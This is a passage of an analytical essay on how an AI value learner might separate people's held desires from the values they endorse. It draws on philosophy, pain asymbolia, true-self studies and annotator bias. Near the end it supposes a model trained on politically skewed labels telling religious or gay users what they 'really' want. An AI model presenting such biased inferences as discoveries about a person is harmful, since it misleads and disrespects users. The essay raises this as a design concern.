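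Lewis used this attitude in a theory of what it is for something to *be* a value. Roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. People can therefore be wrong about values, because what they desire to desire now may differ from what they would desire to desire in better circumstances. A learner based on the theory would have to detect what people desire to desire now and predict how that would change under ideal conditions. Its designer would have to specify which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, which Lewis lists among the questions his definition raises. He also grants that the theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed.

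The philosopher Michael Bratman looks instead at how people organise their lives. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) begins from the fact that people reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as persisting through time. On Bratman's view, a person endorses a desire when they have a policy of treating it as a reason, the policy doesn't conflict with their other policies of that kind, and they actually treat the desire as a reason or are ready to. A smoker, for example, might have a policy of ignoring cravings when deciding how to walk home. They still feel the craving, but they don't treat it as a reason to go past the shop that sells cigarettes.

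A policy of this kind doesn't require a judgement that the desire provides a reason. Somebody might think that a life in music and a life in law would be equally worthwhile, adopt a policy of giving weight to their musical ambitions, and stick to it. It would be hard to distinguish the two desires on Watson's account, since the person judges their objects to be equally good.

Policies also offer an answer to the question of authority. In *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, De Mello Ribeiro (2022) places Bratman in the same hierarchical tradition as Frankfurt, but explains that higher-order policies hold a person's agency together over time and are subject to rational demands for consistency. It isn't in itself irrational to crave a cigarette in the morning and feel sick at the thought of one in the evening, but someone with one policy of ignoring the craving and another of counting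 it as a reason would have to change at least one of them.

A learner looking for policies would need to follow many decisions over weeks or months, because a single remark or purchase would reveal little. It might still misjudge people who follow old policies out of inertia. For example, a manager may put work ahead of friends for twenty years and wish they hadn't when someone finally asks about it.

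### Liking the thought of oneself

Byrnes describes a mechanism in the brain that could produce endorsement. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he defines *valence* as a signal that determines whether a thought stays in mind. If the thought "I could open the window right now" has positive valence, it persists and may lead the person to get up and open the window; otherwise, if its valence is negative, the brain drops it and looks for another. People do things when the thought of doing them has positive valence, which is almost true by definition. Valence differs from pleasure, since a cold person can be motivated to go upstairs for a sweater without enjoying the stairs.

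Valence belongs to thoughts, so an action has no single valence. Someone may like the idea of going to the gym when they think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and dislike it when they think of a loud, cold and smelly room.

In a comment on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Byrnes distinguishes the valence of X from the valence of "myself pursuing X". The two are correlated, but X can attract a person while the thought of themselves pursuing it repels them. The desire is then *ego-dystonic*, meaning that it feels foreign to what they want to be. If the thought of pursuing X attracts them too, they start to say "I want X" and may describe X as one of their values.

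Byrnes attributes the feeling of foreignness to how people intuitively picture their own minds. They imagine a self whose wants are root causes, so any successful explanation of where those wants came from feels like a threat to free will. An urge that someone dislikes having doesn't fit among the self's wants, which is why some drug users describe their cravings as an intrusion. Frankfurt's unwilling addict similarly describes his craving as a force other than his own.

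Byrnes attributes much of this self-directed valuation to a drive to feel liked or admired. His valence series argues that the drive is innate, and in posts from late 2025 he developed the idea under the name *approval reward*. People find it rewarding to think that someone they admire approves of them, even if the approval is imaginary. A smoker alone at home may feel ashamed at the thought of lighting up, even though nobody will ever know. On this account, the shame and the craving both come from reward, and the main difference is that the reward behind the shame is social.

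Byrnes gives the example of a person who stays in bed past the alarm, even though they will probably miss their train and have to walk to work in the cold rain. They like the feel of the pillow but don't like the thought of themselves lying there. Byrnes bets that they would say no if asked whether staying in bed fit their values. But they aren't there by accident, so they must have some desire to stay. He concludes that the person has conflicting desires without having conflicting values.

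Another commenter replied that this *is* a conflict between values, combined with a preference about how to resolve it. If the person found a wooden log in place of their pillow, they would be happy to think of themselves fixing that, so they do approve of being comfortable. Byrnes answered that any conflict between the person's values is already resolved, since they agree that their values favour getting up, yet they are still in bed.

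The log shows that endorsement can depend on how narrowly we describe a desire. A person can approve of liking soft pillows but disapprove of acting on that liking on a working morning. But the commenter's reply still relies on endorsement. He interpreted "I don't always act in accordance with my values" as meaning "I don't always endorse the way my value conflicts resolve". On this reading, comfort counts as a value and endorsement is an attitude to the outcome of the conflict. A learner would still have to represent that attitude.

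The same discussion produced a useful test, which is whether a person would accept having a desire removed instead of satisfied. Wentworth held that an AI aligned with his values should, other things being equal, scratch his nose when it itched, so scratching it was a value, though not a very important one. Byrnes said that he would be just as happy for the AI to stop the itch, but that if he really wanted children, he would not accept the removal of that desire as a solution. Watson had drawn a similar distinction. An unwelcome desire gives a person a reason to get rid of it, and a cold shower may do that as well as satisfying it would, but when someone values the thing they want, only getting it is enough.

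### Another valuation or a different kind of state

All these accounts separate endorsement from the strength of a desire. The unwilling addict's craving is always strong enough to make him take the drug, but he still doesn't endorse it. Nobody could identify the endorsed desires from a list of what people want either, because the willing and unwilling addicts want the same drug.

The accounts differ over whether endorsement is the same kind of state as the desires it concerns. Lewis, Byrnes and Frankfurt (in 1971) treat it as another desire or valuation, directed at one's own desires or at oneself. Watson treats it as a judgement, and Bratman treats it as a policy. Frankfurt's later view is harder to place because it relies on satisfaction, which is a feature of someone's attitudes taken together.

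If endorsement is another valuation, a model can represent it like any other, by adding "myself staying in bed" to the list of things the person may value. This is roughly how Wentworth replied to Byrnes. But the model still has to keep this valuation separate from the others, because the total doesn't show whether the person endorses what they do. Suppose that on a Monday the pillow is worth 5 to someone and the thought of themselves in bed is worth −3. On a Sunday, when they are less tired and have nowhere to be, each is worth 1. The total is 2 on both days, and they stay in bed on both days, but they endorse it only on Sunday.

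If endorsement is a different kind of state, adding the numbers is a mistake. Suppose the squash player's urge to hit his opponent has a value of 4 and his disapproval a value of −10. The total is −6, which counts against hitting him. If the player loses a few more points and the urge rises to 11, the total becomes 1, which counts in favour. On Watson's account, the stronger urge makes the player more likely to hit his opponent but has no effect on whether he thinks it worth doing. To change that judgement would take something that bears on whether hitting people is good.

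A designer who treats endorsement as another valuation could avoid this result by ignoring the urge and using only the disapproval. But they would have to explain why one valuation should overrule another, which is Watson's objection to Frankfurt again. A designer who follows Watson has an explanation, but has to find a way to detect judgements of value. Watson expected it to be hard to tell valuing from desiring by looking at behaviour, because a person who values something is also disposed to try to get it.

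## The pain example and why the distinction is hard to motivate

The reader who questioned Armstrong's separate endorsements pointed out that people dislike pain and also endorse disliking it. This is a good objection because many everyday values work the same way. People dislike being cold, enjoy eating when hungry and care about their friends, and they seldom wish otherwise. If people always approved of the values they hold, a designer could remove endorsement from the model without losing anything.

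There are three arguments for dropping the distinction between held and endorsed values. Both kinds of value favor the same acts, and a single reward process may produce both. Approval of a dislike also seems to follow from the dislike itself, since disliking something helps people avoid it.

### Both levels recommend the same acts

Suppose a learner gives someone's dislike of toothache a weight of 30 and an endorsement of +1. It predicts that the person will take a painkiller and offers to fetch one. It would do the same without the endorsement variable, so no amount of data on painkiller purchases would show which model was right. The model with fewer variables also has fewer ways to be wrong. A learner with an endorsement variable might see someone refuse a strong painkiller before a long drive and wrongly conclude that they disapprove of their own dislike of pain.

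This is a fair point about toothaches, but it doesn't follow that held and endorsed values always agree. Online shops store separate billing and delivery addresses because some people send presents, though most customers use the same address for both. The shop usually copies the billing address into the delivery field unless the customer changes it. A value learner could likewise assume that people endorse their values until it has evidence that they don't. The toothache example is a good reason to use that default, but it doesn't show that a separate variable for endorsed values is useless.

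### One reward process may produce both

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) reports that scientists who study emotion increasingly agree that valence is the common scale for intuitive decisions. He uses "valence" to mean the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling, which Byrnes would call pleasure or displeasure. When people plan, they imagine each option, react to what they imagine, and generally choose the option with the highest overall valence, unless it conflicts with a goal they already have.

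People might decide in the same way whether to keep disliking pain. Someone imagines leaving a hand on a hot stove without minding, recoils at the thought, and concludes that they would rather keep disliking pain. The recoil is the same sort of reaction as the dislike, and the same learning may have produced it. If so, their approval of the dislike is also an output of the reward process, and it seems odd to give it a special place in the model.

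This argument depends on more than the scientists agree on. They agree that valence is the basis of intuitive decisions, but Carruthers says only some believe it is also the basis of deliberate reasoning. If approval is a judgement, as Watson thought, it may not come from valence at all. Even if it does, two results of one process can vary separately. Positive and negative valence share a scale, but largely distinct brain networks process them.

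If the same process produces the dislike and the approval, a learner that treated them as independent evidence would become too confident. What people think can also affect what they feel. Carruthers cites experiments in which people enjoyed a wine more when they expected it to taste good, and felt more pain when they expected something to hurt. Someone who disapproves of a dislike might therefore come to feel it less, so a learner should expect the dislike and the approval to be correlated even when they aren't the same thing.

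### The burn calculation

Someone who dislikes burns is careful around hot pans and so gets burned less often. Because they already value avoiding burns, they have a reason to keep the dislike. This is *instrumental endorsement*, which means approving of having a value only because having it helps secure what that value is about. If all endorsement were instrumental, a learner could work it out from held values and facts about the world, and its designer would not need a separate variable for endorsement.

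Here is the reasoning with invented numbers. In a given month, a cook who dislikes pain has a 0.01 probability of a burn, and one who doesn't has a 0.20 probability. A burn does 10 units of damage in blisters and lost work. The dislike adds 30 units of suffering, because a burn hurts only someone who minds it. The expected losses are:

with the dislike: 0.01 × (10 + 30) = 0.4

without the dislike: 0.20 × 10 = 2.0

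The cook does much better by keeping the dislike. It is worth keeping as long as 0.01 × (10 + s) is less than 2, where s is the suffering from a burn. This is true for any s below 190, so the dislike would still be worth keeping if burns hurt six times as much.

Now suppose a patient has an incurable pain that does no damage and isn't a sign of danger. Being careful won't prevent it. The loss is 30 with the dislike of pain and 0 without it, so the patient would drop the dislike if they could. The cook and the patient dislike pain equally, but only the cook has reason to approve of that dislike.

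This reversal shows that endorsement doesn't follow from the dislike alone, but not that the model needs an endorsement variable. A learner could have worked out both answers from how much each person dislikes pain, how much each cares about injury, and what each one's pain indicates.

Suppose the cook cares only about suffering, not damage. Then the expected loss is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 with the dislike and 0 without it, so even in a kitchen the cook would be better off not minding pain. The cook's original approval must therefore have come from caring about their skin. This makes the dislike of pain an unusual value. Parents who love their child would refuse a drug that ended the love, because they would then take worse care of the child. People who want only to avoid suffering have no such reason to refuse a drug that stops them minding pain.

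Approval of having a value is an *independent endorsement* if it does not follow from that same value. The cook's approval of minding pain is independent because it follows from a concern for skin. But the learner can calculate this approval from that concern. A separate variable for endorsement is therefore useful only when the approval does not follow from the held values and beliefs already in the model.

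### What a person in pain dislikes

The calculation treats the dislike of pain as a single attitude, but the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two. *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (Sobel 2011) quotes the distinction from a draft of Parfit's book *On What Matters*. Someone with a toothache usually has both a *hedonic dislike*, which is a reaction to a sensation they are having now, and a *meta-hedonic desire*, which is a desire not to be in the conscious state of having a sensation they dislike.

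The meta-hedonic desire would be fulfilled if the sensation stopped, or if it continued but the person stopped disliking it. Parfit thought that nothing could fulfil or fail to fulfil the dislike itself. He also thought that people can dislike only sensations they are having, so a patient can want to avoid next week's drilling but can't dislike it yet. He held that people have reasons to want to avoid agony but no reasons to like or dislike particular sensations.

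Sobel accepts that the two attitudes differ, but argues that both could still be desires, since some desires might also concern only what a person is feeling now. He suggests that someone likes one sensation more than another if they have an accurate impression of both and prefer the first for how it feels. This offers a way to measure the strength of a dislike, though not from choices alone. In a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a person who has never felt serious pain briefly wants it for its novelty. Sobel replies that this person wants the pain because it is new, not for how it feels, a difference that a learner would miss if it observed only the choice.

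Neither of Parfit's two attitudes is an endorsement. To endorse the dislike of pain is to approve of being someone who dislikes pain. A dental patient who accepts an anaesthetic acts on a meta-hedonic desire, but this doesn't show whether they want to keep disliking pain in general. If anything, the desire counts against endorsement, because losing the dislike would fulfil it. The pain example looks simpler than it is partly because "of course I approve of disliking pain" can mean little more than "of course I don't want to be in pain".

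Parfit's view about reasons may also explain why endorsement looks unnecessary in the pain example. If people have no reason to dislike the sensation itself, the obvious reason to approve of the dislike is that it benefits them, and a learner can calculate that benefit. Compassion seems different. Someone may want to stay compassionate because they think other people's suffering deserves concern.

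Carruthers offers another possible ground for approving of the dislike. He argues that the unpleasant part of pain represents something as bad for the organism. A rival theory treats it as a command meaning "less of this!" Unlike a command, a representation can be accurate, so a cook might approve of minding burns because burns really are harmful. Pain that signals no harm would then be something like a false alarm. But the cook and the patient would reach the same answers by considering accuracy as by considering consequences, so accuracy doesn't help to separate endorsement from the rest of the model.

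Theories that explain unpleasantness itself as a desire add a further complication. Mitchell's *Liking that it Hurts* criticises the view that a pain is unpleasant because the person has a second-order desire for the pain experience to stop. On this view, the desire must be intrinsic, so that the person wants the pain to stop for its own sake and not, say, because it keeps them from working. An unpleasant pain still need not include an endorsement, because the desire is directed at an experience, whereas endorsement is directed at a value. For example, a person could want the pain to stop and also wish they were tougher.

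Mitchell argues that masochists undermine the theory. A masochist who seeks out pain because it hurts seems to want it to continue, but on this theory, the pain's hurting consists in wanting it to stop. Defenders have to explain how one person can have both desires, and Mitchell finds their explanations unsuccessful.

It also matters which part of pain is bad. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, argues against a narrow form of hedonism by claiming that pleasure and pain are not two distinctive kinds of experience. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, likewise notes that painful and unpleasant experiences seem to have no single sensation in common, which suggests that they are bad because the person dislikes them.

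He then separates two versions of this idea. In the first, the sensation is bad because the person wants it to stop. In the second, which he prefers, the whole state of having the sensation and disliking it is bad. The versions differ about someone who also wants the pain to continue. In the first, that desire has the same standing as the dislike, but in the second it is irrational.

Kahane also argues that the dislike is something a person feels. As evidence, he describes a patient with a brain lesion who reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and shoulder. The patient wanted to avoid it but couldn't describe its quality, exact location or intensity. If Kahane is right, someone who still had an incurable pain but no longer disliked it at all would no longer be suffering. The 0 in the burn calculation depends on this.

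### People who feel pain without minding it

Philosophers have long asked whether anyone can be in that position. Hare (1964) asked whether it is logically possible to feel pain and not dislike it. Kahane notes that philosophers often answer by citing patients who had frontal lobotomies, but tend to misreport the evidence. Those patients generally weren't motivated to end their pain, but it isn't clear that they were completely indifferent to it.

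*Pain asymbolia* is a rare result of brain damage in which people appear to feel pain without being troubled by it. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, described six patients with damage to one side of the brain. Their basic sensation was intact, but they didn't pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and their emotional responses were absent or inadequate. They also seemed unable to learn how to escape or protect themselves. This supports the assumption that burns become more likely when someone stops minding pain, although six patients are too few to estimate how much more likely.

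The patients also appeared unconcerned about their condition. This is puzzling if people approve of minding pain because it protects them. Someone who had lost only the dislike of pain would still care about injury, and should be alarmed by their own carelessness. In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that such patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. In the burn calculation, the 10 units for damage would then fall to 0 along with the 30 for suffering, and the patient would have no reason to want the dislike back. Klein's account also fits the patients' failure to react to threatening gestures, which cause no pain.

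Researchers still disagree about what pain asymbolia shows. Duval and Klein (2025) quote the philosopher Nikola Grahek's claim that it is the only straightforward case of severe pain without unpleasantness or any trace of other aversion. *Pain asymbolia is not pain* argues that the clinical evidence doesn't support that reading and recommends drawing more modest conclusions until better evidence appears. Duval and Klein think the debate will continue until researchers address how to classify the condition neurologically.

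Whichever side is right, the patients' lack of concern shows why it is risky to test endorsement by changing a person and then asking whether they mind. The change may have removed the concern that would have led them to object. A learner should therefore give more weight to what the person approved of before the change.

### The itch and the wish for children

Byrnes distinguishes an itchy nose from the wish for children by whether a person would accept having the desire removed instead of satisfied. Wentworth had already counted relieving the itch as a value also, though a minor one, reasoning that people value satisfying their desires.

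Parfit's distinction explains the difference without referring to endorsement. Someone with an itch wants a sensation they dislike to stop, and either scratching or removing the itch will achieve that. But as Sobel points out, a person who wants to smell a flower doesn't get what they want by losing the desire. The same is true of someone who wants children. Wentworth can therefore list "not itching" and "having children" as two held values, and his model will predict that Byrnes accepts removal only for the itch.

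The test also sometimes gives the wrong answer when we use it to detect endorsement. People with toothache would happily have it removed, although they approve of disliking pain. For pain, at least, it would be better to ask whether someone would give up the *disposition*, with its effects held fixed.

Byrnes guesses that most people would at least briefly consider surgery to get rid of pain and hunger if it carried no risk of injury or malnourishment. He expects they would be horrified by surgery to remove the pull of curiosity and compassion, even if it had no other unwanted effect on their behaviour. No survey supports this guess, but the burn calculation makes the first half plausible. If a reliable alarm kept the cook's risk at 0.01 without the dislike, the expected loss would fall to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is less than 0.4, so the cook should be willing to have the surgery.

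If people would still refuse to lose their compassion under the same conditions, their refusal can't be based on what compassion makes them do. Their refusal is therefore a much better candidate for approval that a learner can't infer from consequences.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* gives a less decisive thought experiment. In it, the philosopher Richard Arneson loves Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and would have a very happy life with them. A pill would replace these attachments and raise his lifetime well-being further. He might refuse the pill because he approves of his attachments, but he might also refuse simply because he loves Sam and doesn't want to abandon him.

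### When endorsement needs its own variable

A person may or may not hold a value, and may or may not approve of having it. The last column of this table gives the change the person would accept.

| Held? | Approves of having it? | Example | Acceptable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A cook's dislike of pain | None |
| Yes | No | A patient's dislike of incurable pain that warns of nothing | Losing it |
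| No | Yes | A love of opera, for someone bored by opera who wishes they loved it | Gaining it |
| No | No | A liking for Britney Spears, for someone appalled at the idea | None |

Only the cook has an endorsed value, because people can endorse only values they hold. The table also leaves out creatures that have never considered the question. Carruthers reports the common view that every organism that can learn what is good or bad for it, even a snail, has valence. A snail can find something unpleasant without any view about whether it should.

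One reason to include endorsement is that it can improve predictions. Suppose a patient in pain is offered a new cure that ends the sensation and a drug that leaves the sensation but stops her minding it. Either would reduce her loss from 30 to 0, so a model that includes only her dislike of pain predicts that she won't care which she gets. But she accepts the cure and refuses the drug, because she wants to face her illness with her ordinary reactions intact. She wants to keep her disposition to mind the pain, but she doesn't value the pain itself, since she is eager to be rid of it.

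Toothaches don't produce such surprises, because few people have to choose between losing a pain and losing their dislike of it. The problem arises much more often with the reluctant sadist in *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, who enjoys hurting people but avoids doing it.

The other reason is that endorsement can determine which changes to a person are acceptable, even if it makes no difference to what they do today. The liking for Britney Spears in the table comes from *Hedonism vs Qualia Preferentism* (2009), which imagines an aesthete who loves opera and fine wine. A mad scientist offers to rewire him so that he enjoys listening to Britney Spears for hours. He accepts that he would be happy, but finds the prospect abhorrent. The essay suggests Parfit might have to call this reaction unreasonable, because he thought likings don't respond to reasons. A value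 learner can record the refusal without deciding whether it is reasonable.

Compare the aesthete with the person who is bored by opera and wishes they loved it. Each could acquire a new taste and enjoy the results, but only the opera-goer wants to. A learner that counted future enjoyment would rewire both, and one that judged the new taste by the person's present tastes would rewire neither, so each rule gets one of them wrong. A designer could correct this by adding "being someone who loves opera" to the list of things a person might value. But the learner would then have to check that entry before changing the person's taste in music, so the entry would function as an endorsement.

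## When people disown what they want

The aesthete and the opera-goer were considering tastes they didn't yet have. Many people already have a desire they reject, and a learner that observes them gets conflicting evidence about what they value. Settling every such conflict in favour of what the person endorses would work much better for some people than for others.

### The reluctant sadist

In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's first post, Johannes Mayer described a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but doesn't endorse hurting people, and so avoids it. Mayer's intuition was that the sadist values not hurting people. He also considered the possibility that the sadist does value hurting people but values other things more. The sadist would then be like a dieter who loves cake but cares more about staying healthy.

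Wentworth and Lorell had instead meant that an inborn response could explain away the sadist's pleasure, as it did the diner's disgust at ant larvae, and leave him less confident that he values other people's pain at all. Mayer accepted this but still thought that the pleasure of hurting people and the wish to make them happy were different kinds of values. He admitted that he hadn't managed to write down the difference.

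All three readings fit what the sadist does today, but they predict different feelings if he wakes up without the urge. If he was trading off two values, he has lost one of them, so he should feel some regret along with the relief, as the dieter might if he lost his taste for cake. If the pleasure was only a misleading signal, he should feel much as he would if a ringing in his ears had stopped. If he condemns the urge because of a different kind of value, he should be glad that he no longer enjoys cruelty, even if the urge never bothered him and he never came close to acting on it.

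A harmless substitute would further distinguish the readings. One commenter suggested that somebody who valued torturing animals could do it in a simulation, where no animal suffers. A sadist who was only trading off values should accept the simulation, because his only objection to hurting animals was their suffering. One who had explained the pleasure away would see no more value in the simulation than in a drug rush. One who disapproved of the urge itself might refuse, because he doesn't want to enjoy cruelty even when it has no victim.

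The explaining-away reading also needs something besides an inborn cause to explain why the sadist distrusts his pleasure. Parental love presumably has an inborn cause too, yet few parents who learn this conclude that they probably don't value their children. Wentworth and Lorell could say that love fits the rest of a parent's rewards, whereas pleasure in cruelty clashes with the sadist's sympathy for his victims. But then the reading gives no reason to discount the pleasure of a sadist who has no such sympathy.

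### A heroin user and a gay man

*Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025) measures a person's values roughly by what they yearn for when they imagine it. Wentworth's own examples include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. He contrasts values with "goodness", which he thinks people mostly absorb from parents, teachers, religious figures and books. Some of these messages, such as the rule against stealing, benefit nearly everyone. Others seem to exist because they make children easier to manage, or because people with a strong sense of disgust want everyone else to share it.

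This makes disapproval of one's own desires look suspect. Wentworth's central example is a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality. The condemnation doesn't remove his attraction to men, but it may make him ashamed of it, or lead him to hide his feelings and become lonely. Wentworth recommends following one's actual values, but warns that people who throw out every social rule at once tend to end up broke, friendless or in prison.

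Another critic asked Wentworth about a sadist who loves torturing animals and has learned from his parents and everyone else that it is wrong. The critic argued that, by Wentworth's definitions, this man values torture and should refrain only if that lets him torture more animals in the long run. Wentworth replied that the man would have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends. But he accepted that if almost all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then *according to their own values* they should do a lot of it. He doesn't think other people have to put up with such values, and he says he would try to stop a person who really wants to harm others.

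A different commenter compared the gay man with a heroin user in a society that condemns heroin. Wentworth's account describes the two men in the same way, because each yearns for something that the people around him condemn and hates himself for it. Yet many readers will side with the heroin user's wish to be rid of his desire, but with the gay man's desire itself. The commenter explained this difference by arguing that people can have false beliefs about what they want to want. On this view, the heroin user is right that he wants not to want heroin, while the gay man is wrong about what he wants to want. The commenter tried to rule out personal bias by replacing homosexuality with a fetish that they disapproved of and thought society should stigmatise, and still saw a difference.

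Heroin may differ from the gay man's attraction in that it "hacks" the reward system, but calling a desire "hacked" shows only that a person has disowned it, not whether they were right to. As Byrnes objected in a comment on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, drug users who talk this way are already expressing their disapproval. The gay man can use the same language and call his attraction a temptation from outside him.

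Wentworth's later comments make heroin harder to dismiss as a fault. He says drugs can already *overwrite* people's values, and compares this with absorbing a new value from other people, which someone may want to avoid beforehand but has no particular reason to undo afterwards. Perhaps a single rush is a fault and a long addiction is a change of values, like ageing. But the commenter who raised the comparison imagined a user for whom nothing competes with heroin any more, not even the things he used to yearn for. If yearning measures his values, the case for quitting weakens as his addiction gets worse.

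A better way to distinguish the two men is by what their disapproval of their own desires depends on. The heroin user can point to his health, his job and his children, all of which would still suffer in a society that didn't mind heroin. If the gay man's main reason is that other people despise him, that reason would disappear once they accepted homosexuality. However, this doesn't settle the case of a man who sincerely believes that God forbids homosexuality.

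### Norms that people make their own

Byrnes thought Wentworth had left out norms that people absorb and then care about for themselves. He imagined a 12-year-old girl who is convinced that crop tops with giant sweatpants are cool. She got the idea from older teenagers and celebrities, but she is deeply enthusiastic about it and would be insulted to hear that she was only copying them. She rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue. She also has a cosy way of arranging her pillows at night that she has never discussed with anyone. The clothes are an *internalised norm*, her parents' advice is a norm she hasn't internalised, and the pillows are a desire independent of any norm. In Byrnes's reading, Wentworth had contrasted only the second and third of these.

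Wentworth agreed that such tastes can be real values. He would say that the girl values the clothes if they attract her in their own right, but that she values being liked if the attraction is really social anxiety or a longing to be liked. A learner could look at whether she drops the clothes as soon as her friends do, as she would if she only wanted to be liked. But she might also drop them if she loved them, because her friends could change her taste again.

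The same distinction applies to disapproval. One gay man may hide his attraction to men only because he fears his neighbours. Another may have adopted the norm himself, so that the thought of living as a gay man repels him even when he is alone. Byrnes's division separates the two men, but it doesn't show that the second man's disapproval is mistaken. He got it from other people, but that doesn't make it mistaken either, since the girl got her taste in clothes the same way.

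Several critics thought the same was true of yearning in general. One pointed out that many societies considered wars of conquest glorious, and argued that much of the empathy people feel today is the product of generations of moral teaching. Another said that Wentworth had defined one group of values by how the mind represents them (as feelings) and the other by where they came from (other people), which is like dividing computers into laptops and machines that run Unix. Many values belong in both groups. Wentworth accepts that culture can install real values, but he is very wary of basing what people ought to want on whatever ideas happen to spread. If both a desire and the disapproval of it can come from other people, a learner can't choose between them by checking which one originated in the person.

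### What observers call the true self

People often choose between someone's desires and endorsed values when they say what that person is like "deep down". The philosopher Joshua Knobe made a standard example of Mark Pierpont, a Christian who disapproved of his own attraction to men. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Knobe said the public tends to locate Pierpont's real self in his desires, while most philosophers locate a person's real self in their commitments and endorsements. The writer Noah Millman, quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), would bet that Pierpont saw the "real" him as the one in conflict, since both the desires and the repression came from him.

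Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested when observers think a change reflects a person's true self. In their first study, 130 people read short stories about people who had changed, such as a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, or the reverse. They chose whether the change came from the person's "true self" (the deepest part of their being), a "surface self" (things learned from society), or neither, and rated how far the person was now being true to themselves. Participants were more likely to attribute moral improvements than moral declines to the true self.

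In the second study, 201 people answered questions about changes that liberals or conservatives would welcome. Conservative changes included a move from homosexuality to heterosexuality, and liberal ones included a move from sexism to egalitarianism. Participants tended to see the true self emerging when the change matched their own politics.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans after registering their plan. The table gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in answers that the effect explains, leaving out variation explained by other factors.

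| Effect on true-self judgements | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Moral direction of the change, forced choice | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Moral direction of the change, rating | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the observer's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The moral effect shrank but remained large. The political effect was much larger than the original estimate, whose confidence interval reached zero. Lee and Feldman had changed the rating scale and let people describe themselves as independent or "other", which may explain some of the increase. They also found that participants tended to see more of the true self in changes that fitted social norms, though most of these correlations were weak (between about 0.1 and 0.3).

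A cheerful view of human nature doesn't seem to explain the results. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues measured how misanthropic 280 Americans were and found that even those with a low opinion of humanity believed in a good true self. A second study found effects of similar size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, although four countries are too few to establish that the belief is universal.

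De Freitas and colleagues also describe an experiment very close to Pierpont's case. Participants read about a man who believed homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with men. Liberals were more likely to assign the desire to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to assign the belief. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a case in which people tend to count someone's desire to do something good as part of her true self even though she rejects it, so observers do not simply go by what a person endorses.

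These findings weaken the comparison between the heroin user and the gay man as an argument against Wentworth. Readers who think that heroin is harmful and homosexuality isn't will tend to see the heroin user's disapproval and the gay man's desire as more real, even if the two men's minds work the same way. The commenter sensibly guarded against this by substituting a fetish, but that was one person's check on their own intuition.

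### Labels that depend on the labeller

Developers often train AI models on human judgements. A developer could ask annotators to read about people with conflicting desires and mark which desire expressed each person's real values. The experiments gave people much the same task, though they didn't study AI annotators. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports that the effect extends to the word "values" itself. Participants were more likely to say that somebody *values* something if they considered it morally good.

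The political mix of annotators could therefore change a dataset's labels. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80% of liberal annotators and 30% of conservative ones say that the religious man's attraction to men is his real value. In a pool of 70 liberals and 30 conservatives, 56 + 9 = 65 people choose the attraction, so it becomes the majority label. In a pool of 30 liberals and 70 conservatives, only 24 + 21 = 45 do, and the label for the same man switches to his disapproval.

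A model that learned from either pool would predict its annotators' labels well and might look accurate if the developer tested it on more of their labels. Collecting more labels from them would make its estimate of their opinion more precise but wouldn't correct the bias. The model could then tell a religious user that he doesn't really believe what he says, or a gay user that he doesn't really want what he wants, and present this as a discovery about him.

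Annotators might disagree less if they had a long record of the person's life instead of a few lines. A developer could also ask them narrower questions, such as whether the person has tried to lose the desire. But annotators who agree can still share a bias, and in a society that condemned homosexuality, nearly all of them might judge that the man was right to be ashamed.

### How far to trust disapproval

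A learner that asked people directly would avoid the influence of the annotators' morals, but social pressure could still affect people's answers. *Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. The gay man may distrust an interviewer and therefore say that he wishes he were straight. In that case he doesn't disown his attraction, and a confidential interview might reveal this.

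Confidentiality doesn't help with self-deception, because the speaker believes what they are saying. One commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* argued that people always act on their actual values while telling themselves stories in which they are good, and that the self-deception itself serves those values. This goes too far, since it doesn't allow for the heroin user who wants to stop and can't. But it does describe how someone could sincerely disown a desire mainly because that lets them feel respectable.

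People are especially likely to disown stigmatised desires, which can be common. Another commenter estimated from the graphs of a large fetish survey that about 35% of respondents were interested in receiving pain and about 40% in being submissive. People who answer such surveys may not be typical, and being interested in something isn't the same as being ashamed of it. Still, a learner that discarded every desire a person was embarrassed about could discard a great deal of what they want. Stigma also affects which desires people question. Autostraddle's *Philosopher Unsure If The True Self Is Gay* asks whether anyone has ever doubted that their true self was straight.

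Yearning also has serious faults as a guide to what people value, and endorsement is a better guide in three cases raised by Wentworth's critics. One critic endorses helping sick friends but finds the thought of driving over with their groceries merely annoying. Another points out that a new relationship is more exciting to imagine than the same relationship ten years later, although the later one may matter far more. A third describes Alex, whose bad childhood experiences left them with a strong feeling that a certain behaviour would keep them safe. As an adult, Alex can see that the feeling rests on a false picture of the world and would like to delete it, but it persists.

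A general rule that lets a learner attribute disapproval to social pressure would also be dangerous. The heroin user lives in a society that condemns heroin, so the learner could dismiss his wish to quit on the same grounds as the gay man's shame. Watson objected to Frankfurt that a desire doesn't gain authority by being about another desire, but the fact that a desire came from other people isn't a reason to discount it either.

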